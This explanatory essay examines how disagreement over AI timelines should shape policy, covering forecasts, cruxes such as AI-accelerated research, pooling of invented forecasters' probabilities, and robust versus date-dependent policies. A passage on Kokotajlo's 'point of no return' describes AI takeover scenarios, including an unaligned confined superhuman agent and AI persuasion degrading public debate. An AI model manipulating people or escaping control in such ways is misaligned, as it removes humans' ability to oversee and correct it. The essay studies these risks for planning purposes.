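# Whether disagreement about AI timelines should change policy priorities

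## What forecasters say about when advanced AI will arrive, and why they disagree

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. It is best given as probabilities over a range of years, though people often quote a single date. Most timelines are about either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. AGI usually means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Transformative AI means AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress.

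Governments, funders and researchers have to decide what to work on first while these forecasts differ by decades. If one adviser expects AGI in two years and another in fifteen, should a government or funder choose different priorities? Two years is barely enough for an agency to write a rule and hire people to enforce it, while in fifteen years a country could found a research field and train a generation of officials.

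### The spread in late 2026

All of the following forecasts date from 2026, and hardly any two concern the same event.

- Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives the shortest. In a November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance at one in three that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, if nobody slows development. Superintelligence here means AI well beyond the best humans.
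- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% for "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November under the headline *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the phrase for an AI agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that there was about a 50% chance by the end of 2028 of companies automating the whole process of AI research and development. The source is Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. Two months later Kokotajlo thought this "slightly more likely than not in 2027", in a debate that Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted.
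- Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and proposes a hard test for it: whether a system trained only on what physicists knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.
- Patel changed position in November. Earlier in the year Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.
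- The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning even odds that it arrives by then. Ord's event is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if its goals were not the ones people meant it to have) and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.
- Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for "full automation", Patel reports. Erdil leaves the phrase undefined.

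Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Ord's interval starts around 2029, after the date by which Legg thinks Minimal AGI is more likely than not, but they could both be right because an agent with ordinary human abilities need not double the pace of science. A 2023 survey shows how much wording can affect forecasts. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers about two similar-sounding milestones. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Both medians are now only of historical interest, but the gap between them is a good reason to ask forecasters which milestone they mean before asking when they expect it.

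Forecasters still disagree when they use the same definitions. In their debate, Kokotajlo and Erdil both estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of self-reinforcing AI progress, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Sarma and colleagues trace such gaps to three questions of fact.

### Whether current methods are enough

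Developers build today's leading systems by training very large neural networks on huge amounts of data, then training them further on tasks. Some people think scaling up this approach will produce AGI. They point to scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. This relationship has held over several orders of magnitude, and they see no principled reason for it to stop.

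Others expect current methods to stall before they reach human-level AI. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan, and that human-level AI needs a different design. Sarma and colleagues also describe a stronger version of this view, in which current systems could not invent the design that would replace them. The date would then depend on when humans have the idea, and extrapolating trends would do little to predict it. Training data may also run short. One estimate has developers using up good public text written by humans some time between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear how far AI-generated text can fill the gap.

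RAND's February 2026 account of AI abilities is out of date, especially in mathematics. It cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar award) by 2040. Patel reports that an OpenAI system solved one in 88 hours in autumn 2026.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checks the scaling argument more directly. In March 2025, Todd named four drivers of progress: initial training on data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), letting models think for longer, and software that lets them act as agents. Todd predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

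This is strong evidence that current methods can achieve a lot on problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about everything else. Ord has objected that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is very little sign of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, so the ability may matter less than people supposed. But Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, grants that models still lack basic learning capabilities, that this limits their productivity, and that it is "totally wrong" to look at a system like OpenAI's GPT-6 and suppose it can automate all white-collar work. Kokotajlo expects such limits to disappear once AI takes over AI research, which means that much of the first dispute depends on the third.

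### How fast AI spreads through the economy

A laboratory can have an AI capability for years before it visibly affects the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a system has the ability, organisations put it to use, and society measurably changes. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the ability will exist, while economists tend to forecast when society will change. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

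One reason to expect a long delay is that American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Regulatory approval also takes time, firms worry about liability and have to reorganise, robots must be built for physical work, and workers and voters may resist. On the other hand, software reaches users almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million within two months of its launch), and a capable enough AI might help firms overcome the obstacles that slowed electricity.

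Evidence from before 2026 mostly favoured the slow view. In one randomised trial, experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools took 19% longer on their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster, and Danish labour data up to early 2024 showed almost no effect from AI. Both results come from tools that are now several generations old. Revenue is a better guide to 2026. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. The speakers in *AI in 2040*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also thought that AI was spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks had not appeared.

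Revenue shows that customers are buying AI, but not that firms have rebuilt themselves around it. Physical work also lags. Erdil predicts that robots in 2027 will fold laundry at roughly human speed, which is far from full automation. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) describes the view that AI is a "normal but transformational technology", like electricity or cars. People who hold this view think the contest is about infrastructure and adoption, and that the year a laboratory first builds AGI matters much less.

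### How much AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters disagree most about a feedback loop. AI companies use AI to write code and run experiments, so better AI helps them build the next model sooner. Erdil describes the strong form of this loop, the "software-only singularity". A company's chips and data stay roughly fixed, AI finds far more efficient ways to use them, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it stops. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and considers it his main disagreement with Kokotajlo, who puts the chance above half.

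Forecasters who expect an explosion and those who expect a steady, visible acceleration agree that AI can speed up its own development. A third group doubts this, because they think progress will run into shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight that AI cannot easily relieve. On their view, a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates research and AI that far exceeds humans.

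The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks on it. As Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the work, the team reviewed internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively put some 80% of it down to AI assistance. The earlier pace is that of March 2024 to October 2025, notes Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, who also reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace rising further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop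 running with little or no human help.)

The estimated twofold speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot rework the figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling is also far below the strong claim of ten years of progress in six months, which would be a twentyfold speed-up. The METR result makes it hard to maintain that the loop does nothing, but it doesn't show whether the speed-up will grow from two times to twenty or stall at three.

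The companies' own figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. By Patel's account, Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 over one summer. These figures measure what goes into research, and Sarma and colleagues had warned that more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

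Patel argues that we should expect more because AI research resembles the part of mathematics at which AI already excels, grinding through conjectures. This has limited value to mathematicians, who want understanding. But AI companies want any recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why it works, and persistent trial and error finds such recipes. The argument is plausible for well-scoped problems, which are the source of nearly all the evidence. One of Lee and Thompson's conditions for imminent self-improvement is that AI must move from narrow tasks to open-ended ones, and METR's data provide little evidence about open-ended tasks. Better measurements may be slow to come, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

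### How long timelines became short

"Short" and "long" AI timelines now refer to shorter periods than they used to, an observation Forethought credits to Helen Toner, whose essay says that long timelines have become "crazy short". Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a short timeline was something like 10 to 20 years. People with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30 years and thought work on controlling it was premature. By the time Toner wrote, people with short timelines were talking about the next five years, and many who were known for long ones expected human-level AI in 10 or 20. Over five years, the average forecast on the site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5.

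Erdil's forecast dates have moved earlier. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median for US economic growth above 5% a year is 2055 to 2060, because AI was making slow progress in common sense, acting independently and physical tasks. Erdil later forecast the full automation of remote work for 2045, and most recently full automation for 2040. These are different events, so the sequence is only a rough guide, but Erdil has said in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* that some earlier predictions were too conservative, notably about mathematics. Kokotajlo's dates moved somewhat later after 2023, then earlier again this autumn.

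METR's assessment prompted another round of revised forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects them, along with sceptics' replies. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) now thinks monumental changes may come "within months rather than years". Todd's review of the past 18 months found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress.

Not everyone thinks AGI forecasts are worth making. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises of AGI are nearly impossible to check in the present, and that the uncertainty itself sustains attention and investment. The concern about incentives is fair, since several of the shortest forecasts come from people at companies that profit from them. But the difficulty of checking was a stronger objection when the predicted dates were decades away. Anyone will be able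 to check Legg's forecast in January 2028, though there may be some disagreement about what counts as minimal AGI.

### Two answers

One view is that policy priorities should depend on when advanced AI will arrive. Christiano wants AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and he considers this urgent because the danger may be a year away. Erdil, whose median forecast is 2040, thinks it is too early to pause. Ord adds that founding a field, writing a book or training students brings large benefits, but only after a number of years. The other view is that good priorities hardly depend on the date. According to Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that society needs a workable plan whichever of them is right, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it is going to need a global treaty. Sarma and colleagues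 would ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive, as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

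## Choosing the event that matters and combining the forecasts

A planner using AI timelines first needs to name the event that a policy must come before. The planner can then combine several people's forecasts of that event into one set of probabilities. Planners who skip the first step average dates for largely unrelated events.

### The event a policy has to come before

Sarma and colleagues offer a good starting point by distinguishing three stages: capability, deployment and societal transformation. Outsiders may not notice when the capability stage begins, because it probably happens inside the company that built the system. Benchmarks also measure narrow skills, while the broad abilities that worry people most are hard to verify in a laboratory.

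Safeguards against misuse have to be ready by the time a dangerous capability exists, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a problem whether or not anyone can buy it. Policy on jobs and training can be timed to the economic effects, which come later and leave more time to watch and adjust. But enhanced unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers can take from job to job all need years of legislative and administrative work, so a labour ministry that waited for job losses to appear in the statistics would be late. Sarma and colleagues also cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

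Even the right stage may give the wrong date, because the chance to change an outcome can end before the outcome is visible. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, calls the end of that chance the point of no return. For people trying to reduce the risks from AI, it is the day they lose the ability to reduce them significantly. AI need not be in charge of anything by then, as three of Kokotajlo's examples illustrate:

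- A company keeps a superhuman AI agent confined, and nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, while safety research falls behind.
- AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but propaganda has damaged public debate so badly that governments and AI projects will not take the risk seriously.

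The confined agent arises at the capability stage and the money-making systems at deployment, while the persuasion tools do their damage before general AI exists. No single milestone can therefore mark the point of no return. Ord, whom Kokotajlo quotes, compares the situation to climate change, where the time for action ends well before the damage occurs.

Nobody can observe a point of no return. Kokotajlo allows that influence over the future may disappear over several years, and that this may already have begun. Forecasters therefore can't build a track record of predicting such a point. A workable substitute is to ask them when a visible event will happen and, separately, how long before or after it the chance to act will end.

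Answers to the second question vary at least as much as answers to the first. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that many people who agree AGI is near still disagree about how fast larger effects will follow. Cotra supposes that by 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

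People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would improve itself for some months, with few outward signs, and then produce centuries' worth of technology in months or even days. People who expect a slow one think AI would also have to automate the physical side of its own production, so the same change would take some years and be visible earlier. Cotra suspects that most sceptics about extreme risks expect research to speed up modestly, or just not to slow down.

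If a government had one adviser from each group, all three would give the same AGI date but imply very different deadlines. Safeguards would need to be in place by 2028 on the fast view and a few years later on the slow view, while the sceptical view may imply no deadline at all. Differing definitions of AGI add to the confusion. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are more likely than others to mean a milder kind of AGI, which makes the gap they expect between AGI and superintelligence look longer than it is.

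### Counting back from the deadline

Once a planner has a date for the point of no return, the deadline for starting follows from a subtraction:

latest useful start = point of no return − lead time

Lead time is the time between starting a policy and its first useful effect. Suppose a government wants inspectors who can test the most capable models inside the companies that build them. Passing the law takes one year, and setting up the office and training its staff takes two more, so the lead time is three years. The government's adviser expects transformative AI at the end of 2032, but also thinks that by the end of 2030 companies will rely so heavily on AI to build its successors that inspectors could no longer change anything. The government would therefore have to start by the end of 2027. If it counted back from the arrival of transformative AI instead, it might not start until the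 end of 2029, and the office would open two years too late.

If both of the adviser's dates were three years earlier, the latest useful time to start would have been the end of 2024. It would then be too late to set up a new inspectorate, and the government would need a measure that takes less than a year to put in place, such as lending some of its existing experts to the companies' safety teams.

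The rule assumes that influence ends abruptly at the point of no return. If influence fades gradually, an office that opens a year late still does some good, and one that opens a year early does more. The rule also assumes that the adviser knows the date, which no adviser does. A planner can estimate the chance that a policy will be ready in time, but this requires assigning probabilities to the years when the point of no return might come.

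### Why the spread should be wide

In a Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues for "broad timelines", meaning that most people should hold a distribution for the arrival of transformative AI that covers both short and long timelines, rather than settling on either. Ord chooses transformative AI as the event to forecast because plans that mature after it are likely to be badly disrupted.

The main argument against giving a narrow range of dates is that peers disagree. Someone who gives a narrow range has to believe that equally informed people are unlikely to see the matter more clearly, but among equals the other person does so about half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

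Ord adds that most of these people have wide distributions themselves, even those known for a single date. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had similar shapes and overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks simply mixing the three would be reasonable. Kokotajlo's later forecast for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked around 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

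Ord divides that forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later terms. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. A wide spread also doesn't entitle a minister to pick the most convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

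Kokotajlo's timelines have since shortened. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Kokotajlo, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ord had divided forecasts for essentially the same milestone by presidential term, and at that time Kokotajlo gave it a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029.

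The biggest reason for the November change was METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The team took it to mean that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

This counts partly against Ord's method. A distribution can extend past 2050 and still give too little probability to the near term, and anyone who copied the percentages for each presidential term into a plan would now be using outdated figures. But if events that forecasters thought 4% likely often happen, the forecasters are overconfident, which is Ord's complaint. The new forecast is also still wide, with at least a one in three chance that the event comes after 2027.

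### Three invented forecasters

In a simple example, a planner combines forecasts from three invented forecasters, Early, Middle and Late. Each gives probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI, as Ord defines it, in three time windows. The last window includes the possibility that it never arrives.

| | By end of 2029 | 2030 to 2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 30% | 20% |
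| Middle | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Late | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Equal-weight average | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Average with Early counted twice | 31.25% | 30% | 38.75% |

The equal-weight average combines the forecasts into a single distribution by averaging the probabilities in each column. For the first window, this gives (50 + 20 + 5) ÷ 3 = 25%. Averaging the median dates instead would lose most of the information. The three medians might be 2029, 2035 and 2050, which average to 2038, and a government that planned for 2038 would ignore the 25% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029.

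In the pooled forecast, the most likely single window is "after 2036", at 45%, but the earlier windows add up to a 55% chance of arrival by the end of 2036. Two officials could each quote one of these figures and appear to disagree.

If the planner gives Early twice as much weight as each of the others, the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 becomes (50 + 50 + 20 + 5) ÷ 4 = 31.25%, and the chance of arrival after 2036 falls from 45% to 38.75%. Doubling Late's weight instead gives 20% by the end of 2029, 27.5% from 2030 to 2036, and 52.5% after 2036. Doubling either weight therefore keeps the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 between 20% and about 31%, although the individual forecasts range from 5% to 50%. To raise that chance to 40%, the planner would have to give Early five and a half times as much weight as each of the others.

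The same calculation applies to the inspectors from the earlier case. If the government starts in January 2027, the office opens at the end of 2029. We assume for now that inspectors can make a difference until transformative AI arrives. The chance that the office opens too late is then 50% under Early and 5% under Late. The pooled forecast gives 25%, or about 31% if Early counts twice.

If the opportunity to act ends two years before arrival, the office helps only if transformative AI arrives after 2031. Spreading the pooled 30% for 2030 to 2036 evenly over its seven years adds about 9 points, so the probability of being too late rises from 25% to about 34%. In this example, a two-year mistake about the point of no return matters more than whether Early gets double weight. Planners tend to argue about whom to believe, but they would often do better to use that time to decide exactly which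 event they need to forecast.

### When an average misleads

Averaging forecasts works only if they are all about the same event. The medians for the two milestones in Grace's survey, 2047 and 2116, average to about 2081, but that is not a forecast of either milestone. Less obvious mismatches are more dangerous. In early 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of about 2033 for AGI. Such sites need criteria that someone can check. Sarma and colleagues point out that this sets a lower bar than many common definitions and probably makes the dates earlier. Mixing that number with survey answers about a harder milestone would make experts and amateurs seem to disagree more than they do.

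Forecasts also come with conditions. Christiano's forecast applies only if nobody slows development. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, but they also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A government deciding whether to slow development needs separate forecasts for acting and for doing nothing, because an average of the two would be useless for the decision.

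A different problem arises when forecasters rely on the same sources. Suppose a fourth adviser joins the three in the example and adopts Early's numbers. An equal-weight average of the four is 31.25%, 30% and 38.75%, the same as counting Early twice. The forecast has moved by more than six points even though the planner has learned nothing new.

Real forecasters also share evidence. Several of them revised their dates after METR's assessment this autumn, so their agreement is partly one piece of evidence counted several times. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. A commenter on Ord's Forethought essay states probabilities closer to those they held before deferring to anyone else, "to avoid deference cascades". Deferring makes this commenter's distribution a bit wider and its median later,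 but also raises the probability of very early dates.

Sarma and colleagues prefer to sort forecasters by their underlying view of technological change rather than average their forecasts as independent data points. Some forecasters expect scaled-up versions of today's systems to be enough, some expect to need new methods, and some expect capable AI to change the economy slowly. Sorting them is a good way to catch double counting, because a planner can weight each line of argument equally instead of each person. (People in the last group are often forecasting societal transformation, so their dates belong in a separate average.) But the government still needs a pooled forecast to estimate how likely its inspectors are to be ready in time, because sorting alone doesn't produce a probability. It makes sense to keep the individual rows of the table next to the average.

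### Whether track records justify unequal weights

It seems wasteful to count all forecasters equally if some have done better than others. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Developments that leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

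| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026, well above average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task (in human working time) that AI completes 80% of the time | Most: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
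| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | The scenario *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | Most: none by now | None |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

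A planner can use probability theory to turn such a record into weights. Suppose the planner trusted Early, Middle and Late equally in early 2025, and Early had given twice as much probability as either of the others to what then happened. Early should now get twice the weight of each of the others, as in the last row of the table of forecasters. Todd's results make this kind of unequal weighting reasonable for questions about what AI can do.

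They don't support a much larger one, because the misses were not independent. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. One misjudged rate of progress can therefore explain several wrong answers. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment, but most of them agreed on this, so their accuracy here gives no reason to favour any one forecaster's view of how fast society will change.

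The record of the *AI 2027* team, which includes Kokotajlo, is also hard to turn into a weight, because their 2025 scenario was somewhat too fast and their model of August 2026 was too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

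A more basic reason for caution is that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions such as elections and wars. AI systems now match or beat the best humans on these, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, yet the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Skill at forecasting next year's AI may likewise not carry over to forecasting AGI. A forecaster can do well over 18 months by extending the recent trend, but a ten-year forecast depends on whether current methods are enough and whether AI research becomes self-accelerating. A good score on FrontierMath questions is only weak evidence of good judgement about either.

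AGI has never arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past AI timelines in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. They see no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh knowledge of AI against skill at forecasting. Relying on good forecasters still requires choosing which ones. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) reports that Samotsvety, a forecasting group to which Sempere belongs, expected relatively large changes from AI, while the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose for a survey on existential risk expected smaller ones.

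Sempere also explains why track records are a poor guide to rare events. Suppose a worldwide catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. Until the catastrophe comes, which takes 50 years on average, the forecaster who says 0% has the better record. A common scoring method adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the forecaster who correctly said 2% finishes only slightly ahead, with 0.98 against 1.00.

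AI forecasts are easier to score than this because AI changes every month, and anyone who predicted "no change" in 2025 has already been proved wrong. But the same difficulty applies to the single event that planners care about most. Doubling Early's weight is defensible on the present evidence. Raising the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 to 40% would mean multiplying Early's original weight by five and a half, and justifying that would require a kind of record that no forecaster has.

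## Testing which policies depend on the date

A disagreement about AI timelines matters to a policy choice only if it changes which option ranks highest. If two advisers expect transformative AI ten years apart but would both fund the same project first, a government can fund it without deciding who is right. To apply this test, a planner lists the options, estimates how much good each would do if AI came early or late, and checks whether the best option depends on the forecast.

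Suppose a government can afford only one of three policies:

- Emergency powers would let ministers halt a dangerous AI project at short notice. Parliament could pass them within months, but they would do less good later, as companies found ways round them.
- A new international agency would inspect AI projects in all its member countries. Before 2030 governments would still be negotiating, so it would do nothing. Given time to mature, it would do the most good of the three.
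- Independent testing capacity means more staff and computers for an existing public laboratory that tests AI models. It does a moderate amount of good whenever AI arrives.

The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better.

| Payoff if transformative AI arrives | By end of 2029 | 2030 to 2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| International agency | 0 | 6 | 14 |
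| Testing capacity | 7 | 7 | 7 |

To find a policy's expected payoff, the planner multiplies each payoff by the probability of its window and adds the results. With Early's probabilities from the previous section, emergency powers have an expected payoff of (0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 5) = 8.4.

| Expected payoff | Early | Middle | Late | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | 8.4 | 7.2 | 5.85 | 7.15 |
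| International agency | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 8.1 |
| Testing capacity | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Middle and Late both rank the agency first, so the government doesn't need to settle their disagreement, even though Late thinks arrival after 2036 is almost twice as likely as Middle does. The disagreement between Early and Middle does affect which policy to choose, because Early would choose emergency powers.

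The agency scores highest on the pooled forecast, but only if the planner trusts all three forecasters about equally. If Early's forecast counts twice, emergency powers score 7.46 and the agency scores 7.23. The order switches when Early has 1.75 times the weight of each of the others, which puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 at 30%. The planner therefore only needs to judge whether that chance is above or below 30%.

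The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the two, using "leverage" to mean a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario comes true.

### What a better forecast is worth

The value of information is how much a planner's expected payoff would rise if it could resolve an uncertainty before making a decision. If the government could learn the true window in advance, it would choose emergency powers in the first two windows, for payoffs of 10 and 8, and the agency in the last, for 14. Weighted by the probability of each window, its expected payoff would be (0.25 × 10) + (0.30 × 8) + (0.45 × 14) = 11.2. The best it can do without the information is 8.1, so the most it should give up for any forecast of the window is the difference, 3.1.

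All of the 3.1 comes from learning whether AI will arrive before or after the end of 2036. Learning which of the two earlier windows it will arrive in adds nothing, because emergency powers rank first in both. Knowing whether it will arrive in 2029 or 2033, for example, would not change the government's choice.

Real forecasts are also sometimes wrong. A study that gave the right answer about 2036 only 70% of the time would be worth just under 1 point. If it were right less than about 57% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the planner ought to choose the agency whatever the study found. And if the study takes a year, and a year's delay would lose more than a point, the government should choose now.

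This helps explain why officials make so little use of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether any particular action would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a given investment or diplomatic strategy would change the date. They also think better forecasting is useful even to a government that won't base its plans on a particular date, because officials can use it to decide what to watch and when to reconsider.

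### Choosing by regret

Planners who distrust the probabilities too much to use them can compare regrets instead. A policy's regret is the gap between its payoff and the payoff of the best policy for the window that actually occurs.

| Regret if transformative AI arrives | By end of 2029 | 2030 to 2036 | After 2036 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| International agency | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
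| Testing capacity | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret chooses testing capacity, although none of the three forecasters would rank it first and it ranks last on the pooled forecast. This choice lowers the expected payoff from 8.1 to 7.0, which may be acceptable to a minister who could not survive a visible policy failure. But the rule does not depend on how likely each window is. A planner following it would still choose testing capacity if arrival after 2036 had a 1% chance, when emergency powers would almost certainly do better.

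The best argument for setting policy without probabilities is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a sound probability estimate requires either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. Forecasters of AI risk have neither, so they rely on personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of each policy are just as uncertain, and some people will reject the values used to score those effects. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

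Their objection is stronger against estimates of extinction risk than against estimates of arrival dates, because new evidence about arrival dates comes in every few months. A government that won't state a probability still acts as if it had one. With the payoffs above, for example, choosing the agency over emergency powers makes sense only if arrival by the end of 2029 is fairly unlikely. It seems better to use rough probabilities and then check each option's regret, especially when two options score almost the same.

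### Sorting policies into robust and date-dependent

A robust policy does reasonably well whether advanced AI comes early or late, while a date-dependent policy is worth choosing only if AI comes within a certain period. Sarma and colleagues recommend sorting policies this way. For governments, they count as robust:

- technical expertise
- the ability to evaluate AI systems
- ways of tracking trends in what AI can do
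- forums for international coordination.

They add safety research for AI companies, and better measurement of capabilities for research funders. Their examples of date-dependent policies are aggressive near-term safety requirements, which assume AI will come soon, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce, which assumes it won't. They want officials to say openly which of their policies depend on when AI arrives.

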